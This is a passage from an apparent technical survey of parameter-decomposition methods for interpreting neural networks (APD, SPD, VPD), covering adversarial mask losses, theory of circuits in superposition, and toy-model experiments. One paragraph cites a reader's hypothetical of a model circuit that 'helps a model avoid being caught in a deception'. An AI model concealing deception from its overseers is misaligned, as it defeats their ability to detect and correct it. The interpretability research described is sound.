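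Backup mechanisms create the opposite problem. If either A or B is enough by itself, the network can lose one but not both. One of them must then count as important, but the rule doesn't determine which. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2025 that, because of such self-repair, a subcomponent can be causally important for an output even though the network would still produce that output without it.

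A stricter condition, called mechanistic faithfulness in 2026, requires every subset of components that includes all the important ones to reproduce the network's output.

The condition also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose the components in set S₁ explain how a model closes a bracket, and those in S₂ explain how it chooses a pronoun. If the condition holds, a network containing both sets still gives approximately the right output on both inputs. Without it, the components that explain one input might disrupt the output on the other, and correct explanations for single inputs would not together explain the model.

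### Choosing the worst masks

There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, and most random draws produce only small errors. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 1, half upward and half downward. Under random masks the typical error is about 2.9, because most of the shifts cancel. The worst masks keep all the upward shifts and remove all the downward ones, for an error of 50. The squared error is then 300 times its random average, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

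Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's loss worked well enough for many toy networks but had serious problems in language models. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use), adds a loss that uses masks chosen to increase the reconstruction error. An optimizer adjusts the sources r by projected gradient ascent. At each step, it computes how the error changes with each source, moves every source in the direction that increases the error, and resets any source outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. In the two-by-two example, with the input (1, 0) and g = 0.8 for the difference part, the optimizer drives r to 0. The mask becomes 0.8 and the squared error becomes 0.01, three times the average with random sources.

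The optimizer can change only the sources, so it cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Training can therefore counter an attack either by raising the importance of the subcomponents that the attack exploits, which the minimality loss discourages, or by changing the subcomponents so that they really are removable.

Starting a new attack at every training step would take a lot of compute, so VPD keeps one set of sources throughout training and improves it by three steps on each new batch of text. Each position in the batch has its own sources, but the text at that position keeps changing, so the attack can't adapt fully to any one passage. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that this is a shortcut. The decomposition might trap the optimizer in a poor attack, and the adversarial loss would then be low even if a stronger attack could raise it.

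The evaluation of a finished decomposition uses a new attack on each batch, with more steps and the same sources for every text in the batch. The sources are shared because a fully free attack can exploit harmless noise, which makes the test too strict. The paper gives the example of a user who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. This edit is unlikely to be tuned to accidental noise in an unrelated text. But if the decomposition has a systematic flaw, the edit could harm the model's performance on many unrelated texts, and a shared attack can find such flaws.

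VPD also keeps the random masks, which prevent training from stalling early on and from concentrating on rare worst cases while neglecting ordinary ones.

### Leftover weights

SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the target's weights, and whatever they miss could contain part of the computation. VPD turns this remainder into a component of its own, the delta component. For each weight matrix,

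Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition. Δ can have any rank, so it could contain something complicated. To prevent this, VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0 on every input, and both the random and the adversarial masks remove it to varying degrees. Removing Δ would raise the reconstruction loss if it did something useful, and leaving it in would raise the loss if it contained something harmful. A further loss, the mean square of its entries, keeps Δ small. The fifth piece in the earlier trick is this kind of remainder, so the masks would expose it too.

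### Subcomponents with two jobs

In the language model, some rank-one subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming activations matched v strongly and another when they matched its negative. Rank-one subcomponents therefore did need a further push toward simplicity, contrary to what Bushnaq and colleagues thought in 2025.

Adding two rank-one matrices usually gives a matrix of rank two, but the sum has rank one if they share an input or output pattern. In a theoretical construction that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share input or output neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance loss doesn't favor splitting a group into its circuits, because the merged piece is needed exactly when one of the eight circuits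 is needed.

VPD's frequency minimality loss adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed. If s is the sum of g^p for one subcomponent over all the token positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a merged subcomponent is needed at 64 positions, 32 for job A and 32 for job B. The importance loss is 64 whether the jobs are merged or split. The frequency penalty is 64 × log₂65, or about 385, for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 32 × log₂33, or about 323, for two separate ones, so splitting lowers the total loss.

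If the jobs often occur together, merging them lowers the penalty. With the relative weights used for the language model, this happens once A and B coincide at seven or more of their 32 positions. That threshold depends on the relative weights and the batch size, so here too the number of parts the method finds depends partly on its settings.

Bushnaq and colleagues justified the logarithm with an argument about description length. A subcomponent that is needed more often has to be described more precisely, because an error in it does damage more often. But they found the formula mostly by trial and error and were not confident that it was the best choice.

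A reader of the post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD questioned the method's reliance on rarely used parts. The reader suggested that the circuits most worth finding, such as one that helps a model avoid being caught in a deception, might be active on a large share of tokens after further training. The frequency penalty is larger for such parts, but VPD can still find them if they lower the rest of the training loss by more than the penalty adds. If several mechanisms are active on nearly every token, however, the inputs provide little basis for telling them apart. Sharkey acknowledged the same difficulty for small arithmetic networks.

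### The five-term loss

VPD adds up five losses. These were the weights for the language model:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are needed often | 0.0001 |
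| Delta size | Weights that the subcomponents leave out | 10,000,000 |

The two reconstruction losses promote mechanistic faithfulness, the frequency loss and the rank-one limit promote simplicity, and the delta loss promotes parameter faithfulness. In both minimality losses, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The losses are easier to optimize when p is high, and they come closer to counting the subcomponents needed for an input when p is low.

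Tuning is still necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues list the weight on importance minimality among the most sensitive settings, along with the learning rates for the decomposition and the attack. If the weight is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Unlike APD's k, this weight can be judged without knowing the mechanisms, by checking how much damage a new attack does and how many subcomponents each input needs. These two measures trade off against each other, so they narrow the choice without settling it.

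One natural way to measure reconstruction is to use the importances themselves as masks, which keeps only what the method considers necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training directly on this measure gives almost perfect scores that mean very little, because the decomposition learns to exploit the measure. The lookup table shows how this can happen, which is a reason for caution about any reconstruction score from a single fixed set of masks.

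### Training without the adversary

To test whether the adversarial loss was worth including, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model again with the same training configuration but without that loss. They compared how well the two decomposed models predicted text at different values of the source r. The adversarial loss made the most difference when r was small, so that nearly all of each unimportant subcomponent was removed. They also found that, without adversarial training, an attack could reach "worse-than-random reconstruction loss".

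Training with random masks almost never tests a network stripped down to its important parts, which is the network a researcher would want to study, because r is rarely small for all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If 100 sources are drawn independently, the chance that all of them fall below 0.1 is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and a language model has thousands of unimportant subcomponents on every token. A decomposition can therefore do well on average masks even if its importance values are wrong for studying the stripped-down network.

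The control run supports only the adversarial loss in VPD. It left the frequency penalty, the delta components and the larger importance function unchanged, so it doesn't show how much each of them contributes. The adversarial loss is meant to make unimportant parts removable in any combination, but the trained VPD decomposition only partially meets this requirement, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

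### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, perhaps in different matrices. In the 2025 toy experiments the researchers knew the mechanisms and could see which pieces belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that applies the description-length principle behind APD. For k groups it minimizes

description length = Σ_i s_i × (log₂k + α × r_i)

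where s_i is the number of token positions at which at least one member of group i matters, and r_i is the group's total rank.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually chooses one of the few mergers that shorten the description most, with some randomness so that one early choice doesn't determine the outcome. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description.

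As before, α determines how readily parts merge. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, so better groupings may exist.

The algorithm also groups subcomponents only if they matter at the same token position. In an attention head, one matrix produces a query at the current token and another produces keys at earlier tokens. The two halves of a single mechanism may therefore never matter at the same position, in which case the algorithm would leave them in separate groups.

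Grouping subcomponents after training also makes VPD's test stricter than necessary. If two rank-one subcomponents form one rank-two mechanism, they should share a mask, because only the whole mechanism needs to be removable. VPD gives each subcomponent its own mask, so it also tests combinations that split the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know whether this caused problems in practice, and suggested that later methods might group subcomponents during training.

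They rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. So most of VPD's findings in the language model concern pieces of single matrices, and they provide less evidence about whether mechanisms spread over several matrices can be separated from one another.

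## Theory: many circuits in one set of weights

The rose and steak matrix shows that two memories can share weights and still be separable. But it is a single linear map that stores two items, so it leaves open whether hundreds of computations could share weights this way if each ran through several nonlinear layers. Several researchers have studied this question on paper by taking many small computations, called circuits, and working out weights that let one larger network perform them all. Because they know the mechanisms in such a network, they can also use it to check whether a test of decompositions accepts the right answer.

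### Packing small networks into a large one

The idea is older than parameter decomposition. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many neural networks in a single set of parameters and could still retrieve each one. They could train each network for thousands of steps without interfering much with the others.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its features are on. Averaging the neurons that connect to both features in a pair gives the answer for that pair. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but this is rare if few features are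 on at once, and averaging dilutes their effect. The result concerns very large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that one version of the width bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, and for a million features that power is about 25 billion.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from AND gates to arbitrary small networks. Their calculation of how errors build up over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) replaced the construction with one that limits the errors.

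In the 2025 version, there are T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and a large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. Each circuit neuron is copied onto S neurons of the large network. Neurons from the same circuit never overlap, and neurons from two different circuits share at most one network neuron. The assignment changes from layer to layer. The weights of a layer are then

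W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

U_t reads circuit t's activations in the previous layer by averaging over the copies, w_t is the circuit's own weight matrix, and E_t writes the result onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer. This sum is already a parameter decomposition, with one matrix of rank at most d per circuit.

### How many circuits fit

The construction depends on four assumptions:

1. At most z circuits are active on any input, and z is much smaller than D/d.
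2. A little noise in an idle circuit does not change that circuit's activations in the next layer.
3. All the activations of an idle circuit are zero.
4. The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The last two mainly simplify the mathematics. The second is essential because circuits share neurons. An active circuit's signal leaks into the idle circuits that share its neurons, with a typical error of about √(zd/D). In the next layer, the idle circuits' weights act on the leaked signal and send some of it back to the active circuits. An idle circuit's weights remain even though its activations disappear, so this second error depends on the total number of circuits. It is about √(zTd²/D²) and accumulates over the layers.

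The construction limits noise by using ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative. Neurons that belong only to idle circuits stay off, so noise enters only through neurons that active circuits are using. The noise would grow much faster if every neuron passed it on, which is why each circuit must use only a small share of the network's neurons.

For even the worst error to stay smaller than the signal, the number of circuits must be below roughly

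T_max ≈ D² / (z²d²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. If D is 10,000 and d is 10, giving every circuit its own neurons makes room for 1,000 circuits. The bound allows about a million if one circuit is active at a time, but only 10,000 if ten are active, and the advantage has gone by about 32.

When one circuit is active, the bound allows the circuits together to have about as many weights as the large network. Bushnaq and Mendel explained that this limit exists because a network's parameters must contain enough bits to specify everything it computes. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a related limit for networks that compute lists of ANDs. If a network has fixed depth and precision and must be able to compute any list in a given family, the number of ANDs can grow only about as fast as the square of its width. The number of features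 that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the construction with weights set by hand. It put 557 circuits of width 4 into layers of 1,000 neurons, which would hold 250 circuits without sharing. If a switch was on, each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own angle, five times in a row. On average, the circuits did better than guessing for the first three rotations, or for the first four if only one circuit was active. But if three were active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some input. Once the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let in more noise, which turned on more neurons.

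In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers said that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. In the tested network, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. But the limit grows with the square of the width. If it also holds for larger networks, a layer of 100,000 neurons could hold 2.5 million such circuits, compared with 25,000 without sharing.

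### Shared weights and separate circuits

Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, like the rose and steak matrix, is a counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues' inference that items stored in shared weights are inseparable, at least for a single layer, where the error estimate still holds. Each circuit reads its input along random directions that involve all the incoming activations, so each weight into a neuron contributes to every circuit that uses the neuron. But the weight matrix is the sum of one matrix per circuit, and subtracting a circuit's matrix removes that circuit and leaves the others working.

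In the 2025 construction, circuits share neurons heavily but share weights much less. At the sizes used in the rotation test, with six copies of each circuit neuron, a circuit occupies 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, so the average neuron belongs to about 13 circuits. It uses at most 24 × 24 = 576 of the million weights between two layers, so the average weight belongs to only about a third of a circuit. The rule that limits overlap between circuits has this effect at any size. "Computation in superposition" can therefore describe a network in which most weights serve at most one circuit, which is not what connectionists meant by superposed storage.

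These constructions show that a network can hold separate mechanisms in shared weights. They don't show that gradient descent produces such networks, a point *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses. Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random one-layer networks already contain enough information to read off the AND of every pair of features. So being able to read a result from a network doesn't prove that the network has a mechanism for it.

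*Rotations in Superposition* also questions whether real models store individual facts as separate circuits. A model that knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need two independent lookups, because both can end in the same answer and use the same neurons. If models save space this way, a decomposition might find one part for "sequences that end in Paris" and no separate part for either fact. This would partly support the connectionists, whose argument was about single propositions. The suggestion is speculative, but Bushnaq added that his early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, rarely found more rank-one circuit pieces than there were neurons in a layer. He doubted that any real model comes close to one circuit per weight.

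### A correct decomposition that fails the test

Even without an adversary, the number of dimensions that circuits need depends on what counts as success. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated this number for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features, stored as random directions, when k random features are on. Each neuron's threshold is halfway between the two cases it has to distinguish. For very large m, the vector that the layer reads from needs about 16k log m dimensions if the expected number of wrong answers must approach zero. It needs only half as many if the probability that all the answers are right must approach one. The two figures differ because the neurons share the same noisy readings, so one unlucky case produces many errors and raises the average. Choosing a better threshold cuts both figures to a quarter. These results are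 for random inputs, and VPD's adversary sets a much stricter standard.

Suppose 10,000 of a network's circuits are idle on some input, but each still adds either 0.001 or −0.001, at random, to an output whose correct value is 1. The contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. Removing any one of these circuits changes the output by only 0.001, and removing all of them changes it by about 0.1. But if an adversary removes only the 5,000 or so with negative contributions, the rest add up to about 5, five times the correct value.

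The decomposition in this example is correct, because its pieces are the circuits the network was built from. Yet a method that required low error under every possible ablation would have to reject it. To keep the worst error down to 0.1, the method could leave only about 200 of the idle circuits fully removable and would have to label the other 9,800 important. The network would then appear to use nearly all of its weights on every input, as in the connectionist picture, even though it consists of separate circuits.

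In general, if n idle circuits make equal contributions, the worst error is about √n/2 times the typical error. So the adversary gains more from many tiny contributions than from a few larger ones. The overlap rules in *Circuits in Superposition 2* reduce the number of idle circuits that can contribute to a given output, which should limit this kind of attack. But an attack could also raise the noise enough to turn on extra neurons, and the errors could then spread as they did in the rotation test.

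### One attack for many texts

Because of this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD with one attack shared by a whole batch of texts, which should expose systematic flaws without exploiting random noise.

To see how well this works in the example above, suppose that each idle circuit's sign is random and independent on each text, and that the adversary chooses one set of circuits to remove to push the output upward on all B texts. It does best by keeping the circuits whose contributions are positive on most of the texts. With many texts, the average push is about 5 × √(2/(πB)). The table compares this with a systematic flaw, in which each piece pushes the output in the same direction on every text.

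| Texts that share one attack | Push from random noise | Push from a systematic flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 5 |

Sharing the attack distinguishes noise from systematic flaws, but Bushnaq and colleagues used batches of only 128 texts in their reported evaluation. At that size, the attack in the example still reaches 3.5 times the ordinary noise level of 0.1. That figure would be higher with more idle circuits and lower if the noise also varied between the 512 tokens of each text. The language model's decomposition fails even a shared attack if the optimizer runs for long enough. The failure could come from a flaw in the decomposition, from noise that the attack exploits, or from both. The published scores come from the same texts on which the optimizer chose the attack. Trying the attack on new texts could help show the cause, because an attack fitted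 to noise should lose most of its effect there.

Bushnaq and colleagues also accept that removing idle circuits can change the output. They call an account that omits these circuits "*mostly* mechanistically faithful" because the circuits matter only for extremely rare combinations of ablations. In the example, if someone removed each idle circuit with probability one half, the chance of shifting the output by 1 would be less than one in 10⁷⁵.

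People don't choose edits at random, though. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology, as in the earlier example, would remove related circuits, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns that errors in similar circuits can add up systematically. Such an edit could do more damage than the calculation for random edits suggests, even if nobody designed it as an attack. Bushnaq and colleagues propose judging robustness by the ablations that researchers would realistically want to make, so whether a decomposition is faithful would depend partly on what people intend to do with it. They say that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

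### The ping pong network

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes the construction that Bushnaq and colleagues cite in support of VPD's frequency penalty. This construction has the opposite problem. Because it has no noise, its circuits survive any attack, but so do decompositions that lump unrelated circuits together.

Exactly one circuit is active at a time. In the smallest useful case, each layer has eight main neurons, and each circuit is an ordered pair of positions (i, j). The input number starts at neuron i, then alternates between neurons j and i from layer to layer. At each step, the network multiplies the number by a weight that belongs to that circuit and adds a bias. A few extra neurons carry the addresses i and j. They keep every main neuron off, except the one the circuit uses in that layer, by adding a large negative number to it.

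There are 64 pairs, so the network can hold 64 circuits. Gibson's formula gives a width of 19 neurons for the most compact version, while Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with 21. Gibson also tested a larger version, with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a layer of 1,280 neurons. Without sharing neurons, those circuits would need 131,072. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers can repeat the step.

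The weights between the main neurons of two layers form an eight-by-eight matrix, with one weight for each circuit. The correct decomposition has 64 pieces, each with a single nonzero weight. But the matrix can also be split into its eight columns or its eight rows, which are rank-one pieces too. Each column contains the eight circuits that start at the same neuron, and each row contains the eight that end at the same neuron. In each of these three decompositions, every input needs exactly one piece, and removing any combination of the others changes nothing, because they either multiply an activation of zero or feed a neuron that is off.

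Parameter faithfulness, minimality, low rank and robustness to ablation therefore don't distinguish between these decompositions. A researcher who found the eight columns would see that each mattered for eight unrelated kinds of input and might conclude that the network had no individually meaningful parts. VPD's frequency penalty favors the 64 separate circuits.

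## Experiments on toy models whose mechanisms are known

The ping pong network has known mechanisms because its weights were designed by hand. Most tests of APD and SPD used networks trained by gradient descent on artificial tasks so simple that the researchers could say beforehand which parts the weights should contain. These toy models can show whether a method finds the right parts when they exist. They provide evidence about superposed storage only if the parts share weights and the researchers identified the parts correctly.

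### Many features in a few hidden units

The smallest toy model receives five numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero on any given input. It squeezes them into two hidden units and then tries to reproduce all five. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each input feature. The network uses W on the way in and the same matrix turned on its side, Wᵀ, on the way out:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

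Here x is the input and b is a list of biases. After training, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1.2 and each bias is −0.45. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, its output is 1.44 − 0.45 = 0.99. The two neighboring corners get 0.445 − 0.45, just below zero, and the two far corners get a large negative total, so ReLU sets all four outputs to zero.

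When only the first feature is on, the output stays the same if we keep the first column of W and set the other four to zero. The expected mechanisms are therefore five rank-one matrices that add up to W, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each input needs only the matrices whose features are on. Singular value decomposition cannot find these five matrices because it never produces more pieces than the rank of W, which is two here and ten in a larger version with forty features and ten hidden units.

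To measure success, the researchers took each column of W and found the component whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. A direction match of 1 means the columns are parallel, and a size ratio of 1 means they have the same length. The table compares the APD scores in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with the SPD scores that Bushnaq and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Target model | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
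|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

These scores compare one column at a time, so a single component containing all of W would also score 1 on both. APD's components can have any rank, so the evidence that it separated the features comes partly from plots of the five-feature model, where each component has one main column. SPD's pieces have rank one, so all the columns of a piece lie along the same line. In the five-feature model, W's columns point to the corners of a pentagon. One piece cannot match them all, so SPD's scores are enough to show that the pieces are separate in that model.

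APD's components were shorter than the columns of W they were meant to match. The components still added up to W, so roughly a tenth of each column must have ended up in components meant for other features. APD's developers suspected that the simplicity loss conflicted with reconstruction, and that overlap between the features in such a small space added noise which the components learned to copy. APD was also brittle on the five-feature model. To get a good result, the developers had to calculate attributions from the decomposed network instead of the target model, a change that did not help in other experiments. SPD has no loss that shrinks its components, and it gave the same result across random seeds, with less tuning.

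This model hardly tests the connectionist claim, because each weight sits in one column and is used for only one feature, even though each hidden unit is used for many. Setting two weights to zero would remove the first feature from the small model.

### A matrix that should stay whole

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained versions of both models with an identity matrix, which passes activations on unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. All the features go through the identity, so a good method should split W by feature and keep the identity whole. SPD's pieces have rank one, so at best it can represent a two-by-two identity with two pieces that are both important on nearly every input.

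SPD did this. In the small model, it had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix and used five for W and two for the identity, while the rest shrank to almost zero. In the large model, it found one subcomponent of W for each of the 40 features and used ten for the identity. The direction match for W was 1.000 in both models, and the size ratios were 0.992 and 1.031, respectively. APD failed on this model.

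The identity does not split into one piece per feature because a piece that acted only on the first feature would have to map the other four to zero. The hidden patterns of those four features are corners of a pentagon, so they span the plane, and a linear map that sends them all to zero is zero everywhere. The matrix W does split, because the five features enter it along five separate axes. In general, a matrix can be split into one piece per feature only if the incoming patterns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), unless a later nonlinear step hides the difference.

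The identity matrix is a useful control because a method that always reports many parts would have failed this test. A transcoder, for example, could keep adding narrower pieces. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that allowing SPD or VPD more subcomponents did not increase the number used in any model the team had decomposed, including several toy models.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

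The test that comes closest to superposed storage uses a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. It receives 100 features, each between −1 and 1 and usually zero, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. A residual connection, which bypasses the hidden layer, carries x to the output. The hidden layer therefore only has to compute ReLU(x), but for twice as many features as it has neurons.

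A fixed random matrix first places the features along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Every direction involves all 1,000 dimensions, and each neuron has one weight per dimension, so a single weight helps to read many features. Connectionists call this superposed storage.

One simple solution is to give 50 of the features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, and it spread the computation for each feature over several neurons. The researchers concluded that it computed all 100 functions, and they expected to find 100 mechanisms.

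APD started with 130 components for the 100 functions, because some components stop responding to any input during training. It found a component for each function, and each of these components used mostly the same neurons as the target model did for that function. The components were again too weak, this time mainly because top-k selection had spread some functions over several of them.

The researchers then ran the network 10,000 times on an input in which only feature 42 was on, removing a random half of the components each time. The output barely changed unless the component for feature 42 was removed, in which case it was badly wrong. They repeated the test on ordinary training inputs, where the errors fell into two clusters. Removing unrelated components usually caused little error, but some components also helped process a second feature, and removing one of them caused a large error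 whenever that second feature was on.

This test resembles the random masks that SPD later used in training, although it removes components completely and does not search for the most damaging combination to remove. It is good evidence that the method separated most of the 100 functions even though they shared individual weights.

However, the result also depends on the inputs. The 100 directions are linearly independent, as 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions almost always are. When only feature 7 is on, the output depends on the hidden layer's input matrix only through that matrix's effect on feature 7's direction. So the input matrix splits equally cleanly into one piece per feature whatever its weights are, even if they are random. The experiment tests whether an optimizer can find this split, which is hard enough that APD made mistakes, but it isn't evidence that training organized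 the weights into modules.

### A known answer that changed

The hidden layer's output matrix turns the activations of the 50 neurons back into 1,000 numbers. APD split this matrix into about 100 parts, one for each feature, and its developers took this to be correct. Like APD, SPD split the input matrix into 100 pieces, but it split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were all important together, which amounts to a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had originally been unsure which answer was right for the output matrix, but they decided that SPD's was.

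They were probably right, for the same reason that the identity matrix is not split. The patterns of 99 features span the hidden layer's 50 dimensions, so a linear piece that ignored those 99 features would have to ignore the remaining one too. Bushnaq and colleagues also pointed out that SPD's components reconstructed the network more cleanly and fitted a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. But for half of the decomposed weights, the supposedly known answer had been a guess, and the researchers revised it after seeing a new method's results. So SPD's success on this matrix is weaker evidence than its success on the pentagon.

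SPD also needed a suitable weight on its importance loss. When the weight was too low, several pieces of the input matrix responded to the same feature. When it was too high, SPD split the output matrix, as APD had done, and the importance values of the correct pieces fell far below 1. Reconstruction also became much worse, which a researcher could have noticed without knowing the mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues later traced the erroneous splitting of the output matrix to negative importance values. *SPD paper report*, a log of the original runs, explains that such values are harmful partly because they remove the training incentive to make the importances sparse. A small mistake in a loss function can therefore produce parts that don't exist in the network, and the researchers had some chance of noticing this in a toy model whose mechanisms they knew.

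### Mechanisms spread over several layers

The researchers next divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25 and trained the network on the same task. Each function could use neurons in both layers. Given 200 components, APD found the expected ones, with weights in both layers. But it made more mistakes than on the one-layer model, and more of its components handled two functions instead of one.

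In the two-layer model, SPD split each layer's input matrix by feature and treated the two output matrices as one block of rank 50. For unknown reasons, its pieces made the neurons contribute slightly more to each function than they did in the target model, which did not happen with one layer or three. SPD also successfully decomposed the three-layer model, which had 102 features and 17 neurons in each layer, while APD struggled with anything deeper than two layers. However, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that SPD's results for the multi-layer models depended on the random seed.

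### What the fifty neurons were doing

In a June 2025 post, another group, supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, challenged the assumption behind this family of toy models. They argued that the network had not learned to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and that its low error came from an unintended feature of the design. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) extends the post, which has the same title.

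The accident lies in the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, and the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Suppose that features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03, and that only feature 2 is on, with a value of 1. The residual connection then delivers 1 to output 2, as it should, but it also delivers 0.03 to output 1, which should be zero. The hidden layer has to supply ReLU(1) = 1 for output 2 and −0.03 for output 1. For all features together, its real task is

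y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a 100-by-100 matrix of these small corrections.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this task and reproduced the original results. They then changed M. If the network were computing 100 functions, it should still beat the simple solution when M is zero, but on sparse inputs it did no better. The simple solution ignores half of the features, which gives an average error of 0.083 per feature. They also took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, and its advantage disappeared at once. This rules out the possibility that M was only needed to get training started.

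The trained network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the size of the entries of M until they reached about 0.03, and then shrank. A width of 1,000 dimensions produces almost exactly this much overlap. APD's developers had chosen that width because the trained network beat the simple solution there, while smaller widths caused more interference. They may therefore have unknowingly picked the amount of mixing that maximized the network's advantage.

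The neurons' input and output directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where M has its largest eigenvalues, which suggests that the network uses M. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights by factorizing M alone, without any training on the ReLU task. These weights had lower error than the simple solution over a range of mixing strengths, but not as low as the trained network's, so nobody has fully worked out what the trained network does.

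APD's developers had called the task "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, but they said they hadn't been able to settle the question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that beating a baseline doesn't establish what a network computes unless someone also checks the mechanism.

Some of the decomposition results still hold. The input matrix splits by feature, as it would with any weights, and the half-ablation test shows that APD's components had mostly separate effects. But the researchers had assumed that the network contained 100 separate ReLU computations because they had trained it on 100 separate ReLU functions, and that inference doesn't hold. The tests on this model therefore don't show that APD or SPD can decompose a trained network that computes in superposition.

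### A better test case

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a toy model that could fill this gap. They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and trained 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for 100 features, with an average of two features active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network learned only 50 of the functions. They then trained it to minimize the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight.

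To see why this helps, suppose that one network has no error on half of the features and an error of 1 on the others, while another has an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first network and 0.56 for the second, so training with squared error favors ignoring half of the features. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so training with the fourth power favors spreading the error across all features.

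The trained network did spread it. The simple solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times higher than the trained network's. The researchers found the same kind of result with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

They then found that each feature turns on a fixed set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and that each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for the others, and ReLU removes the small negative activations. The output matrix approximately inverts the input matrix, so it maps each codeword to the matching output. To test this, they copied the activation sizes of one feature onto the codeword neurons of another, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output always belonged to the feature whose codeword neurons received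 the copied activations.

When the researchers kept the codewords and replaced all the other details with three numbers, the loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords of their own design did about as well. Although they could not fully explain the remaining differences between individual weights, this analysis is a much firmer basis for a known answer than the task alone, because it comes from examining the weights.

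Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to use the network to test APD, SPD and other methods. By the argument about linearly independent patterns, a correct decomposition should split the input matrix into 100 pieces and leave the output matrix as a block of rank 50. In the basic version of the model, each input weight connects one feature to one neuron, as in the pentagon model, so the weights aren't shared. The researchers also trained a version with a random embedding, in which they are shared, and found the same solution. That version would be the better test of the connectionist claim.

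### An induction head

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. The input is a sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker appears at a random position and again at the end, and the network must predict the token that followed the first marker. In the sequence "d, marker, k, a, f, marker", the answer is k.

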